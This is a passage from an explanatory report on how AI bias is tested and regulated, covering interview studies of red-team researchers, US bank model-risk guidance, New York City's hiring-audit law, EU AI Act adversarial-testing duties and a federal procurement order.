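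Twenty participants treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work, and they wanted efficient search methods because there are far too many possible prompts to try. The other two treated it as a way to detect content they had already defined as unacceptable, such as hate speech. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although some thought it would help.

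A search for successful attacks shows that a model can fail without showing which people it fails. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants often hadn't considered who would be at risk, so their tests could reveal little about bias.

Participants used their own judgement to decide much of what they tested. One filled most of his dataset with requests for illegal advice because he thought this more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. These choices may all be defensible, but nobody could infer them from an attack success rate.

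Ten participants reused existing datasets, partly to compare their results with earlier ones. They also adopted the earlier definitions of harm and rarely questioned them. One said that BeaverTails, a dataset with over 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly repeats the same actions in different words. Repetition can make progress look larger than it is. If 50 of 100 successful prompts are versions of the same request, a developer can halve the attack success rate by fixing one fault.

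Most participants used software to judge the replies, and eight included some human judgement. One found that a language model used as a judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Another said researchers should test such judges before relying on them. OpenAI cut off one participant's laboratory because its red-team prompts had broken the company's terms of use. Such terms may therefore prevent outsiders from finishing a test.

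The interviews provide less evidence about what happens inside companies, because only three of the 16 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the 60 others. The interviewers all trained in human-computer interaction, and they concluded that red teaming needs more of that field's methods. Their training could have affected how they interpreted the interviews, but it is less likely to have affected simple counts, such as how many people tested only single questions.

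Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared industry exercises and surveyed the research literature for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and found that people use the term "red-teaming" very loosely. The exercises differed in what the testers attacked, who took part and what happened to the results, and their purpose was often vague. So if a company says only that it has "red-teamed" a product for bias, its claim is very hard to refute.

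Majumdar and colleagues recommend adding policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field to the team. They want the team to attack the model and also to examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the people involved should write down what the system must never do, which would give later testers something definite to check. They write that an organisation need not fix every problem the team finds, but that the exercise is only for show unless there is a process for acting on the findings.

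Majumdar and colleagues draw on military history for examples of organised dissent. After analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The example shows that an organisation can make disagreement part of somebody's job, but it does not show that mixed teams find more bias, which Majumdar and colleagues did not test. Weidinger and colleagues found that members of a group were no better than outsiders at getting a model to attack that group.

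### Effective challenge in banks

Since April 2011, US banks have been under pressure to organise dissent about the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose. That month, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models.

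The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes this as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. They need to know enough to find faults, be independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get the model changed.

A reviewer who lacks independence, competence or influence may achieve little. Suppose a bank builds a loan model from the records of people with unbroken careers. A data scientist on the development team would know how to find the gap in the data, but might not want to delay a colleague's project. A lawyer from another department would be more independent, but might not notice that people with career breaks were missing. A junior risk analyst might notice but be unable to stop the launch.

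Along with effective challenge, Schwartz and colleagues wanted AI developers to adopt the banks' "three lines of defence". One team builds and uses the model, a separate team oversees its risks, and an audit team checks that both are doing their jobs. This way, the people who want the model to succeed don't decide whether it is good enough. But all three teams have the same employer, so none is as independent as an outsider.

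US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new text keeps effective challenge but is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

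The 2026 version gives banks considerable freedom. It treats the rigour of a review as more important than how the bank is organised, and it allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limits. Internal auditors should check whether other teams' reviews are rigorous, not repeat them. The 2011 guidance named pay as a way to encourage people to challenge models. The new version warns about conflicting incentives but doesn't mention pay.

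Effective challenge could also miss bias altogether. The regulators' guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences and doesn't mention discrimination. If a model rejects women who would have repaid their loans, the bank loses some business but may never notice. Other laws forbid discrimination in lending, but a reviewer who looked only for risks to the bank might not test for it.

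The regulators say they drew on supervisory experience and comments from the industry. They give no figures on how often a challenge led a bank to change or reject a model, so it is hard to know how well the practice works. Minutes of a review meeting can show that reviewers asked questions, but not that they would have found a serious fault. Planting a fault in a model would test whether they can find one, just as it would in an audit. If they found the fault but the launch went ahead anyway, that would suggest they had the expertise but lacked the standing to stop it.

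### Later guidance on generative AI

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised to ask for information about how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to settle many concerns about AI themselves. According to Quartz (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk management frameworks.

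Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, and uses the federal government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". One of its 16 components is headed "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a program that rejects loan applicants should get more independent validation than one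 that summarises meetings.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that this framework is not enforceable either, but that it still shows banks what examiners may ask about. An examiner's question may be enough to make a bank run a test, but the bank will normally choose which one.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further and required a particular bias test by law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

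An independent auditor has to calculate impact ratios by race and sex. An impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. An audit based on real applications would include people with career breaks, whom the imagined vendor left out of its sample.

The law does not require the employer to do anything about the gap, as Gaebler and colleagues note. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The figure might help a rejected applicant who sued under another law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the hope that job-seekers would read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, which would push employers to choose better tools. That works only if applicants can easily find the audits and have other employers to choose from.

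Auditors also have to make several choices the city left open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. If the tool scores men and women equally but recruiters then reject more of the women, only an audit of the whole process would find the gap. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the reliability of the data and the coverage of different groups. They work for a company that built software for these audits, so they have useful experience and a commercial interest.

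Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer can say that a recruiter makes the real decision, and an applicant can't check. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that uses no such tool from one that uses a biased tool and doesn't disclose it.

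Employers' discretion can also make the published audits misleading. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 30 get ratios below 0.8. If those 30 then decide that the law doesn't cover them, the public will see 70 audits, all meeting the four-fifths threshold. Each report would be accurate, but together they would give a false picture of hiring software in the city.

New York State's comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to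 AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but the difference suggests that passing the city's review was weak evidence of compliance.

The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a press release from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has since promised more active enforcement. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and increase after that, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), so a large employer might decide to risk not disclosing.

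Employers normally choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to be too demanding. According to a study cited by AI Audits USA, three firms produced more than half of the published audit reports. A few specialised firms may do more consistent work than many inexperienced ones, but if they all overlook the same problem, it will go undetected in most audits.

### The EU's duty to attack one's own model

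Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

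The Act lets the developer choose which attacks to try and does not define what success rate would be too high. The Commission can ask for the results, run its own evaluation, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than New York City's, but an official who wants to call a test inadequate has to argue what a good test would have been.

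This duty also focuses mainly on risks other than bias. The Act's introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination as possible systemic risks, but the voluntary code of practice that many developers use to show compliance singles out four others for every developer to assess: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could test its model thoroughly for all four without learning how it treats women. Other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in uses such as hiring.

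### Political neutrality in federal contracts

The US federal government has tried to prevent political bias through its own purchases. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must let the agency cancel and charge the vendor for removing the system if the vendor breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers.

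The order doesn't include a test or a pass mark, and its principles can conflict. If the evidence mostly supports one side of a dispute, as with tariffs, a truthful answer may not look neutral. The second principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. An agency could show that a chatbot gives mostly left-leaning answers and still not know whether anyone intended it.

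The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no example from the right. A vendor might therefore test only for a lean to the left.

The table compares the three rules.

| | New York City's hiring law | Article 55 of the EU AI Act | US federal purchasing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that a test could refute | "We published a current audit" | "We tested the model adversarially and dealt with the risks" | "We did not intentionally build in a partisan view" |
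| Who picks the test | The city sets the measure, and the employer picks the auditor | The developer, using recognised methods | The agency and the vendor |
| Who sees a bad result | The public, if the employer publishes | The developer, and the Commission if it asks or the developer reports | The agency, if the vendor discloses it or a user complains |
| What follows | Nothing for a bad ratio; a fine for no audit | A duty to reduce the risk, with possible fines or withdrawal | A chance to fix it, then loss of the contract |

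None of the three rules sets a limit on how biased a system may be. New York City's comes closest, because anyone can compare a published ratio with the four-fifths rule. It is also the only one that depends on the public seeing the result, so it is much less effective when employers don't publish.

### Fixed tests or open-ended challenge

Regulators who want to go further could require every company to pass the same fixed test or require independent testers to look for whatever faults they can find. Companies have good reasons to prefer a fixed test. They know in advance what counts as failure, and two companies with the same product should get the same result. A fixed test also takes little work to repeat. Open-ended testing can take much more. One participant in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a red-teaming competition that produced more than two million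 conversations, far too many for people to read.

Equal treatment is the strongest of these arguments, because Zollo and colleagues found that the choice of attacker can reverse a ranking of chatbots. If a regulator based fines on a red team's results, a company's fine could depend on which team did the testing. An impact ratio avoids this problem, provided the auditors use comparable data.

Nobody can write a fixed test for a fault they haven't thought of, so open-ended challenge can find faults that fixed tests miss. Outsiders found biases in Twitter's cropping algorithm that the company's own comparison had not covered, and Amsterdam's pilot exposed biases that the developers' checks had missed.

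Companies can also learn to pass a fixed test without becoming fairer, as the experiments on d-hacking showed. The interviews suggest that public red-team datasets carry the same risk, since many of their prompts are near-copies of one another. A simpler form of gaming, seen in New York City, is to avoid the test by deciding that it doesn't apply.

One interview participant, whose work was meant to help check models against the EU's AI Act, chose 22 risk categories before testing began. Another collected real attempts to misuse a chatbot, then sorted them into six types. Choosing categories first makes results easier to compare, but testers can miss unexpected harms. Sorting afterwards can catch those harms, but another researcher might sort the same conversations differently.

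A regulator could use open-ended challenge to find faults and a fixed test to measure them. Suppose reviewers discover that one company's hiring tool penalises career breaks. It would be fairer to add applications with career breaks to the next year's test for every company than to fine that company at once. The regulator would have to keep the new applications secret, and reuse some of the old ones so that it could compare one year with the next.

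The reviewers would need the qualities that banks look for in effective challenge, and standing would probably be the hardest to secure. In New York, the applicants rejected by a hiring tool had the most reason to challenge it, but most employers in the compliance study had published nothing for them to challenge.
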